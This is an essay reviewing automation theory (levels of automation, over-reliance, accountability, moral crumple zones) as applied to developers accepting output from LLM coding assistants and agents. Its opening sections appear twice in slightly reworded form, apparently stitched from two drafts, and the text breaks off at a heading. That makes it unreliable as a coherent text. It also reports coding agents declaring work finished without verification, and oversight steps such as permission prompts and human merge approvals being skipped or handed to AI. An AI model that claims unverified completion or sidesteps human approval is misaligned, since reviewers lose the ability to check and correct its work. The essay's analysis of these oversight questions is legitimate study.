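# Does the tool-agent distinction in automation research predict when developers accept LLM output and stay accountable for it?

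## What it means to accept LLM output and to answer for it

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people use, supervise and rely on machines that take over part of a task. The field developed around pilots and plant operators, and its recurring questions are who decides, who acts, and when people rely on the machine too much or too little. Software developers and designers now face these questions with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and generate text, including program code, in reply to a request. In interviews, some sort LLM assistants into tools and teammates, and say they accept a tool's work more readily because it stays clear who answers for the result.

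That explanation covers two outcomes, acceptance and accountability, that don't always occur together. Acceptance means that somebody lets the output take effect. Accountability means that somebody has to explain and justify the result to a person or body that can impose consequences. A team can accept a change that none of its members could explain, and a designer can reject a generated layout that she understands perfectly. So the tool-agent distinction might predict what people accept but poorly predict whether anyone can answer for it.

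### From the Tab key to the pull request

Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, compared 90 systems, 58 commercial and 32 academic, and found that both groups had moved through the same three styles of use. The oldest is the inline suggestion, which GitHub Copilot made popular in 2021. As a developer types, greyed-out code appears at the cursor, and she can press Tab to keep it. Chat spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The developer describes what she wants, gets code back, and often copies it into her own files by hand. Coding agents arrived around 2024. From a single request, an agent can call the model many times, edit files across a project, run commands, and try again when something fails. Products such as Copilot and Cursor now offer all three styles in one editor, so the name of the product a developer uses tells you little about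 how she works.

Not all users are programmers. Lau and Guo also describe designers who turn mock-ups into working web pages, and product managers and marketers who make demos without knowing how to code. Some of these people never look at the code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the popular name "vibe coding" for this practice, in which people judge AI-written software by what it does instead of reading it line by line.

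People who share a project need a way to keep each other's mistakes out of it. They store the code in a repository, which records every change and who made it. A contributor edits a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those edits to the main version. In code review, other people read the edits, comment, ask for changes and eventually approve. Merging then adds the edits to the main version, which everyone else builds on. Many projects require a minimum number of approvals before a merge.

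Coding agents now enter this process much as a human contributor would. GitHub (2025) says that a developer delegates a task to its agent, which works in the background and then requests her review. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five agents across 61,453 repositories up to June 2025. OpenAI's Codex, then about five weeks old, had opened 411,621 of them.

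### Four moments of acceptance

"Accepting" AI output can refer to any of four acts, and they differ in what they set in motion.

Keeping a suggestion is the smallest form of acceptance. The developer presses Tab or pastes in a block of code, and the code is now in a file on her own machine. She can delete it a minute later without anyone else knowing.

With an agent, a user may have to approve an action, such as running a command or changing a file, before it happens. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has permission modes ranging from one in which the user reviews every action to one that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most subscription plans an automated check would vet actions by default, in place of the user. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many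 were clicking by reflex. That may well be right, but Anthropic also grants that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, and an approval rate cannot separate users who read and agreed from those who just clicked. I find it more informative to compare this rate with the one for Claude's proposed plans, 39% of which users rejected.

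## What it means to accept LLM output and to answer for it

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people use, supervise and rely on machines that take over part of a task. Researchers first studied pilots and plant operators, and they still ask who decides, who acts, and when people rely on the machine too much or too little. Software developers and designers now face these questions with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate text, including program code, in response to a request. In interviews, some of them sort LLM assistants into tools and teammates, and say they accept a tool's work more readily because it stays clear who answers for the result.

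That explanation combines two outcomes that can occur separately. Acceptance means letting the output take effect. Accountability means having to explain and justify the result to a person or body that can impose consequences. A team can accept a change that none of its members could explain, and a designer can reject a generated layout that she understands perfectly. So the distinction between tools and agents might predict what people accept but predict poorly whether anyone can answer for it afterwards.

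### From the Tab key to the pull request

Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, compared 90 systems, 58 commercial and 32 academic, and found that both groups had moved through the same three styles of use. In the oldest, inline suggestion, greyed-out code appears at the cursor as the developer types, and she presses Tab to keep it. GitHub Copilot made this popular in 2021. Chat spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The developer describes what she wants, gets code back, and often copies it into her files by hand. Coding agents arrived around 2024. In response to a single request, an agent can call the model many times, edit files across a project, run commands, and try again when something fails. Products such as Copilot and Cursor now offer all three in one editor, so a developer who "uses Copilot" may be working in any of these styles.

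Not all users are programmers. Lau and Guo also describe designers who turn mock-ups into working web pages, and product managers and marketers who make demos without knowing how to code. Some of these people never look at the code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the popular name "vibe coding" for this practice, in which people judge AI-written software by watching what it does instead of reading it line by line.

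Developers who share a project use code review to keep each other's mistakes out of it. They store the code in a repository, which records every change and who made it. A contributor edits a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those edits to the main version. During code review, other people read the edits, comment, ask for changes and eventually approve. Merging then adds the edits to the main version, which everyone else builds on. Many projects require a minimum number of approvals before anyone can merge.

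Coding agents now enter this process much as a human contributor would. GitHub (2025) says that a developer delegates a task to its agent, which works in the background and then requests her review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers 456,535 pull requests by five agents across 61,453 repositories up to June 2025. OpenAI's Codex, then about five weeks old, had opened 411,621 of them.

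### Four moments of acceptance

"Accepting" AI output can refer to any of four acts, and they differ in what they set in motion.

Keeping a suggestion is the smallest form of acceptance. The developer presses Tab or pastes in a block of code, which is now in a file on her own machine. She can still delete it without anyone else knowing.

Before a coding agent runs a command or changes a file, it may ask the user for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has permission modes ranging from one in which the user reviews every action to one that bypasses the prompts. Increasingly, users no longer take part in this step. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would vet actions by default, in place of the user, on most of its subscription plans. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a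 sign that many were clicking by reflex. That may well be right, but Anthropic also grants that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, and an approval rate doesn't distinguish users who read and agreed from those who just clicked. Users' responses to Claude's proposed plans are more informative, because they rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval.

Merging turns a private decision to accept LLM output into a shared one, usually involving a second person. GitHub uses "accept" in this sense when it tells developers that their original pull request stays untouched until they accept Copilot's changes by merging them. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who receives Copilot's pull request for review does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. The reason,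 according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, is that whoever asked for the work should not also provide the independent check on it.

That second reviewer can sometimes be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the requirement. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. If a repository requires one approval and has the setting on, a developer can write a change with an assistant's help, open the pull request under her own name, and have Copilot approve it. She may then be the only person who has looked at the code.

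Deploying means running the merged code where people depend on it. In a company, an operations engineer may do this, or an automatic process that somebody set up years ago. Strangers deploy open-source software when they install the next version. Automation that tests or releases code often has access to passwords and other secrets, so by default GitHub doesn't run such workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them. Repository administrators can drop that step to get test results faster (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The app builders that Lau and Guo describe can go from a typed request to a running website, so a designer may pass through all four moments without noticing any of them.

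Four people can accept the same bug fix: a developer who asks an agent for it and approves the agent's commands, a colleague who approves the pull request, a maintainer who merges it, and a release engineer who deploys it. Each can reasonably say that checking the code was mainly someone else's job. A study that counts Tab presses therefore measures a different decision from one that counts merges, and often different people make those decisions.

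### Answering for a result

People use "accountability" for many good qualities, from openness to decency. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition fits software well. He defines accountability as a relationship between a forum and an actor, who may be a person or an organisation. The actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility, he argues, the actor is merely supplying information. They can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and a forum's veto also counts.

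For a developer, the forum might be a manager, a client, a court or the maintainers of an open-source project. Bovens also counts professional peers as a forum, and code review looks a lot like a small one because the author has to defend the change and the reviewer can ask questions and refuse it. The fit is imperfect because accountability in his sense concerns what somebody has already done, while review mostly happens before the code has done anything. The reviewer who questioned the author may also have to answer questions later if the code fails.

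This definition also excludes some things that people mistake for accountability. A repository's history shows who opened, approved and merged a change, and some agents leave a signature; Li and colleagues found Claude Code's pull requests by searching for a line naming Claude as co-author. Such records help a forum find someone to question, but they don't oblige anyone to answer questions. Permission prompts let developers control what an agent does next, but clicking on one doesn't require them to justify anything. The formal model of vibe coding by Ge and colleagues consists of a developer, a project and a coding agent. It represents the developer's judgement as a function that takes an output and returns accept or reject, plus feedback. The model therefore covers acceptance but not accountability, because it doesn't include a forum.

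An AI system cannot be the actor in this sense. An LLM can explain its code on request, sometimes very well, but it has no obligation to do so and faces no consequences if a forum finds the explanation inadequate. When Copilot approves a pull request, it adds an approval without adding a person who can answer for the change.

When several people are involved, a forum has to choose whom to hold accountable. Bovens describes four strategies: hold the organisation to account, or the person at the top, or any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers individual accountability the fairest, but it requires the most knowledge of who did what. It is also awkward to apply when an LLM wrote the code, because the largest contribution then came from none of the people involved.

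### When nobody answers, and when the wrong person does

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated her argument for machine learning.

The "many hands" barrier hides who caused a harm. Software comes from groups of people who build on components by other groups, and Cooper and colleagues add that a ready-made AI model is itself the work of many hands before anyone builds on it. The "bugs" barrier hides fault, because if everybody treats errors as a fact of nature, nobody has done anything wrong. Better debugging tools have weakened this excuse, since they can turn an unavoidable bug into negligence, but the statistical character of machine learning makes it more plausible to say that errors just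 happen. Blaming the computer hides the person behind it, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Under ownership without liability, everyone can see which company owns the software, but the company's terms of service disclaim responsibility.

Of these, blaming the computer bears most directly on the distinction between tools and teammates. Cooper and colleagues argue that describing systems as intelligent casts them as agents who could deserve blame. If they are right, calling an assistant a teammate should make it easier to shift blame onto it. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, so whether the label has this effect is an empirical question.

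Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, went further and argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible, because a responsible person must have known the relevant facts and had control over what happened. An ordinary machine's manual specifies what it will do, so the operator is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from the specification. This arrangement fails for machines that learn during operation. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adapts to traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting that was costly to miss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias says that as programming moves from writing explicit instructions to training systems, the programmer turns from a coder into a creator of "software organisms" whose behaviour she can no longer check.

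Matthias rejects the obvious reply that a human expert should check the output and take responsibility for it. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, which is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that a machine may also be too fast to supervise, or supervision may be too expensive.

Matthias's argument applies less to AI-written code than it first seems to. Nobody can tell from an LLM's internals what it will produce next, but a competent developer can read and test the code before it does any harm, and she can decline to merge it. She therefore keeps a kind of control that the elevator's manufacturer had lost. How much control she has in practice depends on the time and skill it takes to find out whether an output is right. A three-line suggestion takes very little of either. But for a marketer who cannot read code, or a team with more agent pull requests than it has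 time to check, Matthias's point about economics starts to apply. Even then, they still have to answer for the decision to use code that nobody had checked. Matthias allows something similar in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warning.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She examines the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots, whose experience was mostly in monitoring automated aircraft, had to recover from a stall amid contradictory alarms. All 228 people on board died, and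 American news coverage centred on the pilots. Elish writes, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." US regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their press coverage. It shows that blame can fall this way, but not how often, and she says she is writing more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Still, the same pattern could plausibly occur in software, for example when a reviewer has ten minutes to review a 3,000-line pull request at a company whose policy makes the approver responsible.

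When nobody answers for a result, the confusion is visible, but a crumple zone looks orderly from outside because someone is named, apologises and is perhaps dismissed. A survey that asks developers whether it is clear who is responsible would count the crumple zone as a success. An accountability gap here therefore means a result for which nobody both answers and had the knowledge and control needed to answer. This includes results that nobody answers for and results that the wrong person answers for. An organisation can also answer for a result, provided it gave its staff the means to check it.

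### Four things that travel together

Older research on automation classified machines by the functions they took over and the authority that went with them, and rarely as tools or agents. Elish cites Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who in 2000 defined automation as any device or system that does, wholly or partly, what a human operator did or could have done. They added a ten-step scale of how much the computer decides. Neither the definition nor the scale depends on what people call the machine. The term "teammate" came later, and by 2025 Li and colleagues were using it for coding agents in general. Yet they describe the human's role as setting goals and permissions and reviewing the final changes, which is not how most people treat a colleague.

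Four things need separate names: decision authority (the power to settle what will be done), the AI's capability, the role name people give it, and who answers for the result. GitHub's approval setting directly changes only the first. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. That assessment is advice unless the setting is on, in which case Copilot can submit an approval that counts. Turning the setting on gives Copilot some decision authority without changing the model or its name, but doesn't settle who answers for a mistaken approval.

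People call agents teammates but don't call autocomplete one, and agents also tend to do more, hold more authority and produce much longer outputs. If developers accept more output from "tools", the name may not be the reason, since one line may be easier to check than forty files.

The two outcomes give four cases:

| | Somebody answers who had the knowledge and control to do so | Nobody does (accountability gap) |
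|---|---|---|
| **Output accepted** | A reviewer reads an agent's change, merges it, and can defend that decision when it fails | A team merges a change that nobody understood; afterwards no one comes forward, or a junior approver takes the blame |
| **Output not accepted** | A designer rejects a generated layout and can give the client her reasons | An agent's security fix sits unread until someone exploits the flaw, and looking at it was nobody's job |

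We can test this by keeping output quality and length the same while varying either the role name or how much decision authority the person keeps. The share of outputs in the top row should change if the tool-agent distinction predicts acceptance, and the share in the left-hand column should change, especially among accepted outputs, if it predicts accountability. Either could happen without the other. For instance, tool framing might raise acceptance by making people feel in charge, without adding to what they know about the code, and the extra acceptances would then fall in the top right. Whether accepting was wise is a separate question that depends on how good the output was, and the older terms misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting it when it would have helped) refer to that question.

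The rows are easy to measure because editors and repositories log keystrokes and merges, but the columns take more work. Measuring them requires answering the questions that Cooper and colleagues draw from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. It also requires finding out whether the accountable person had the time, skill and power to say no.

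## What automation theory says about authority and over-reliance

An experiment that varies how much decision authority people keep needs a way to measure that authority. Automation researchers have had scales for this since 1978, and for almost as long they have had theories about why people rely on machines too much or too little. They developed both for undersea robots, cockpits and refineries, where a decision is usually an action such as opening a valve or changing course. The theory applies unevenly to code, because a single code change can contain a dozen decisions.

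### Scales of authority

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no computer of the time could run an underwater robot alone, so an operator on the surface had to share the job with one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, condensed the ten levels roughly as follows:

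1. The computer offers no help. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
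9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Two of these steps matter most for coding tools. The action boundary, between levels 4 and 5, is the step from an AI that only suggests to one that produces the work, subject to approval. The decision-making boundary, between levels 5 and 6, is the step from required approval to an optional veto, so at level 6 the computer goes ahead if the person doesn't respond.

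According to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), Sheridan and Verplank built their levels of automation by assigning each of five functions (getting, selecting, starting, approving and telling) to either the person or the computer. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in when the computer tells the person what it did. This difference affects accountability because people can't explain or justify an action they never heard about.

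Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a shorter scale for a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. At their five levels, the person works alone (manual), receives recommendations (decision support), consents to each action before the system takes it (consensual AI), can veto the system's actions (monitored AI), or has no part in the task (full automation). The same two boundaries separate the three middle levels, which may be why Microsoft researchers later found the scale convenient for a survey of developers. Endsley and Kiris worried that operators who have to take over when automation fails may have lost the skill or no longer know what is going on. They blamed this loss of awareness mainly on the shift from actively working on a task to passively following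 it.

A single level of automation doesn't show which part of the work the computer does, so Parasuraman and colleagues gave separate levels to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A security scanner that reads every file in a project and ranks the weaknesses it finds is highly automated at the first two stages but hardly automated at the last, because it doesn't change the code. They also argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer choosing a level should first consider its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be.

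Endsley and Kaber had already made their own ten-level scale in the 1990s, which assigns monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it to the person, the computer or both. Their scale also shows how hard it is to put levels in order. At level 7, the computer alone generates the options and the person selects one. At level 8, the person helps to generate options again, but the computer selects. A developer who picks one of an agent's three patches may have more or less authority than one who contributes ideas while the agent picks, depending on how good the three patches are.

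### Too much reliance and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied much of the field's vocabulary for how people respond to automation. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all affect use, but Parasuraman and Riley considered it hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much. Misuse is over-reliance, which they linked to monitoring failures. Those failures depend on the operator's workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays what it is doing. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground, and operators in some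 paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have improved their work.

Parasuraman and Riley usually attribute disuse to false alarms. Suppose an automated reviewer examines 1,000 code changes, one of which has a serious security flaw. It catches 99% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound changes. On average it will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false, because sound changes far outnumber flawed ones. A developer who gives up on the alarms after a week is behaving sensibly, but she'll also ignore the real one. Designers cause this when they set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is.

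Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without regard for how this affects the people involved, which leaves the operator with whatever work remains. A software company would be doing this if it gave everyone coding agents, set a target for merged changes, and left the reviewing to whoever had time. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so a reviewer who approves everything may be responding to a decision made by senior management.

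The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described how such jobs go wrong. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when she has to take over, with something unusual going wrong. She also won't have a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to develop one.

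Monitoring an automated system is no easier, since Bainbridge cites evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is deeper when a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the decisions involved. Bainbridge calls monitoring those decisions "an impossible task", because the operator has no good basis for checking them and can only ask whether they look acceptable.

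Some of this does not carry over to software. A reviewer can reread a pull request, run the code, or come back tomorrow, so the half-hour limit has little bearing on code review, though it may well apply to someone watching an agent's commands scroll past. The loss of skill carries over better. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Developers who learned to program before LLMs are in a similar position to those operators.

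Her account also suggests why a capable person might sensibly turn down help. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. For LLM output, the corresponding concern is the time and skill needed to check whether the output is right. Ignoring a suggestion isn't disuse if checking it takes longer than writing the line.

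Kaber and Endsley describe a role that resembles the code reviewer's. A "passive information processor" observes what another controller has done, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. They argue that because someone else has done the planning and weighed the options, this person has a poorer grasp of the situation if she has to step in. An automated check that gives no warning can make things worse. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats set wrongly, and only one person on board survived. The crew had not checked the settings themselves, and the warning system they relied on had failed. Researchers call this automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, instead of checking other evidence. A reviewer who merges a change because all the automated tests passed takes a similar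 risk, particularly if the agent wrote the tests.

Lee and See argue that trust in automation should be well calibrated, meaning that it should match the automation's real capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so a developer can distrust a change and still approve it to meet a deadline.

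Besides being calibrated on average, trust needs resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust, and specificity, meaning that it should depend on the particular function and moment. A developer with specific trust might accept an assistant's tests almost unread but check its date calculations line by line. She would also partly reassess the assistant whenever the vendor replaced the underlying LLM, which is a lot to ask when vendors do so every few months.

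Lee and See say that people base trust in automation on what it has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers made it for (purpose). Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be fragile. Few developers can tell how an LLM arrived at a particular line, so they must rely heavily on performance, which they can learn about only by checking the output.

### One bug fix made four ways

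Suppose a theatre's website charges some customers twice because the page is slow and they click "Pay" again. The fix is to ignore a second payment of the same amount from the same customer within sixty seconds. This mostly works, but it also discards the second order of a customer who buys one ticket and then quickly buys another for a friend at the same price. Now suppose the same code is produced in four different ways.

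With inline suggestions, the developer finds where the site handles payments, decides to compare amounts and times, and types most of the condition. The tool suggests the rest of the line in grey text, including the number 60, and she presses Tab to accept it. She has made nearly all the decisions, except perhaps the choice of 60 seconds. She can check the line quickly, and she answers for it, first to her reviewer and later, if customers complain, to her manager.

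When a developer uses chat, she pastes in the code and a customer's complaint and asks for a fix. She gets back thirty lines of code and a clear explanation. The LLM has diagnosed the problem and picked the rule, and she decides whether to use the fix. She can check it if she knows the payment system. She still answers for the code because she put it into the project under her own name.

In the next version, she assigns the complaint to a coding agent. It searches the repository, edits four files, writes tests and opens a pull request, which a colleague approves. He formally has the authority to decide. Both can check the change, but neither has worked through the problem. They may both have to answer for the change, she because she delegated the work and he because he approved it.

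Finally, suppose the team has a rule that merges the agent's pull requests after an hour if the tests pass and nobody objects. Everyone is in a meeting, so the agent's choice stands. Anyone on the team could have checked it during that hour, but no one was required to. When the theatre's manager asks what happened, the team lead who introduced the rule can explain it, but not why the agent chose sixty seconds. There is an accountability gap if nobody on the team had a realistic chance to check the change.

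The table places the four versions on the scales. The ratings for the four stages are judgement calls.

| | Ten levels | Five levels | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inline suggestion** | 4 | Decision support | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Chat** | 4 | Decision support | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| **Agent, approval needed** | 5 | Consensual AI | High | High | High | Medium |
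| **Agent, merges unless stopped** | 6 | Monitored AI | High | High | High | High |

Inline suggestion and chat rank the same on both single-number scales, although the LLM did much more of the thinking in the chat. The four-stage model separates them, and so would the distinction between shared and traded control. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same thing at the same time, as they do when finishing a line of code together. In traded control, one hands the task over to the other. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, treat the question of which to use in cars as an open debate.

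The two agent versions differ only in what happens by default, so a comparison between them comes close to isolating decision authority.

### What an approval covers

The action boundary is blurrier for software than for refinery valves. Advising someone to open a valve is separate from opening it, but the thirty lines of code suggested in the chat window are the same thirty lines that will later run on the theatre's website. Crossing the boundary can just mean that the agent, rather than the developer, puts the text in the file, so the clearest boundary left is the merge.

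A bigger difficulty is that one output contains many decisions. Before the code can run, somebody or something has to decide what counts as the same payment, how long the site should remember it, what the customer sees when the site ignores her second click, and what happens if the first payment failed. The colleague who approves the pull request decides only whether to merge it, and he may never have noticed that the sixty seconds was a choice.

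So each of the agent's decisions needs its own level, rather than one level for the agent as a whole. For the merge, the agent is at level 5, because nothing happens without approval. For the sixty-second window, it is closer to level 9, because it picked the number and told nobody, unless the pull request's description happens to mention it. The colleague can still block everything in the change by withholding approval, but when he approves it, he is only deciding on the parts he recognised as open to choice.

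A toy calculation shows how quickly this gets worse with size. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each unstated choice in a change, independently of the others. The chance of noticing all of them falls to about 35% with ten choices (0.9 to the tenth power) and about 12% with twenty. Real reviewers don't work like this, because one odd choice may prompt a closer look at the rest, and most missed choices are harmless. Still, the chance of missing something seems to rise with the size of the change. Approving twenty small changes one at a time and approving one large change that contains them all are both level 5.

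Reviewers have always had to cope with choices that human programmers don't announce, but a colleague has to answer when a reviewer asks why she chose sixty seconds. An LLM may have generated its reason only when asked, and nobody is accountable for that reason unless the developer who delegated the task adopts it as her own.

Bainbridge advises that when people must monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when this isn't the most efficient way. For a coding agent, that might mean small pull requests with the assumptions listed at the top. This would slow the agent down, and speed is much of the reason for using one.

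### Whether levels are any use

Some automation researchers think the scales were a mistake. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the idea that designers can divide a job by listing what people do better and what machines do better. (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a type of list that goes back to 1951.) When a machine takes over a task, the rest of the job changes too. New tasks appear and people adapt, so the useful question becomes how people and machines coordinate. For example, a team that hands its coding to agents takes on a lot of reviewing, which a scale of who does the coding doesn't measure.

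David Kaber, who helped build one of the ten-level scales, gathered further objections in a 2018 article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists three: that some levels should never be used, that levels don't address the right design question, and that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. The objection about responsibility is correct. Level 5 requires somebody to approve, but it doesn't specify whether that person understood the change or whether anyone will ask her about it later.

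Kaber wanted to keep the scales and refine them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that after 65 years it might be time to give up on them. They see little evidence that levels predict performance, workload or awareness in complex work, and they note that the main review of the laboratory evidence covered 18 studies, only four of which used anyone other than students. They also report that several airlines trained pilots with a fixed hierarchy of levels and later abandoned it. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, so the combinations don't fall into a single order from low to high. Their other example is a drilling conference where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. This is weaker evidence, because the engineers may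 just have been reluctant to speak up.

Endsley (2018) defended the scales in the same debate, in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. Sheridan, who started this line of work, was more pessimistic. EE World quotes him as arguing that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that design will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. John Lee, co-author of the review on trust, suggested that using several perspectives may work better than refining a single one about who does what.

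Jamieson and Skraaning make a good case against using levels to predict how well people will perform in a control room. Their case is weaker against using levels to describe who has to act before an output takes effect. A repository's settings show whether a merge needs approval, and reading them requires no theory of human performance. But their airline example also applies to software. A developer can let an agent edit files freely, make it ask before running commands, and require two approvals for a merge, so no single level describes the arrangement.

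### Levels for coding agents

Software researchers have nevertheless produced new scales, usually by analogy with self-driving cars. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose six levels in *Agentic Software Engineering*. At level 0, developers write code manually. At level 1, a tool completes a few tokens, and at level 2 it generates a block of code from a description. At level 3, agents turn a technical goal, such as "add a caching layer", into a set of changes. At level 4, an AI system receives a broad mandate within one domain, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and sets its own goals. At level 5, it can do so in any domain.

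The scale measures how vague a request the AI system can handle, which is closer to capability than to authority. Both agent versions of the theatre's bug fix are level 3 because the developer made the same request each time, even though only one agent needed approval. The accompanying definitions don't help much. Hassan and colleagues first define autonomy as the capacity to formulate goals and agency as the capacity to carry out plans towards a given goal, but they later use autonomy for formulating the plan. An agent that receives a bug report and works out its own fix has agency but not autonomy by the first definition, and both by the second. Hassan and colleagues insist that accountable human ownership remains necessary at any level of capability, and they warn that higher automation tends to replace failures of execution with failures of supervision.

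Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, come closer to measuring authority. They rate an agent system on five attributes by reading its code instead of running it. Two attributes concern impact (what actions the system can take, and in what environment), and three concern oversight (how the agents interact, how people can see what is happening, and when the system consults a person). Each attribute gets a low, middle or high autonomy rating. Three researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They rated seven as never consulting the user on at least the relevant part of the work.

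The three values of AutoGen's human input setting, "always", "terminate" and "never", don't reliably show how much authority an agent has. With "always", an agent asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. An agent set to "always" can therefore fall on either side of the decision-making boundary, depending on whether it waits for a person. A system can also have one agent that consults the user while several others work unsupervised.

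Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that approval points are hard to rank. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on which actions require approval. I think it also depends on what the person can learn at that point. Fifty requests to approve a click may give her less control than one well-timed request to approve a plan.

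Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, tie autonomy levels to evidence. They treat an agent's report that it has finished as a claim that needs independent support, such as a test run after the last edit. From 45 real coding sessions, they estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any such check (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Evidence doesn't settle who has authority or who is accountable, but it makes both more meaningful because it gives the approver a basis for deciding.

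### Four predictions

The theory suggests four predictions about developers and LLMs. Automation researchers state the second more or less directly, and the other three are inferences from their work.

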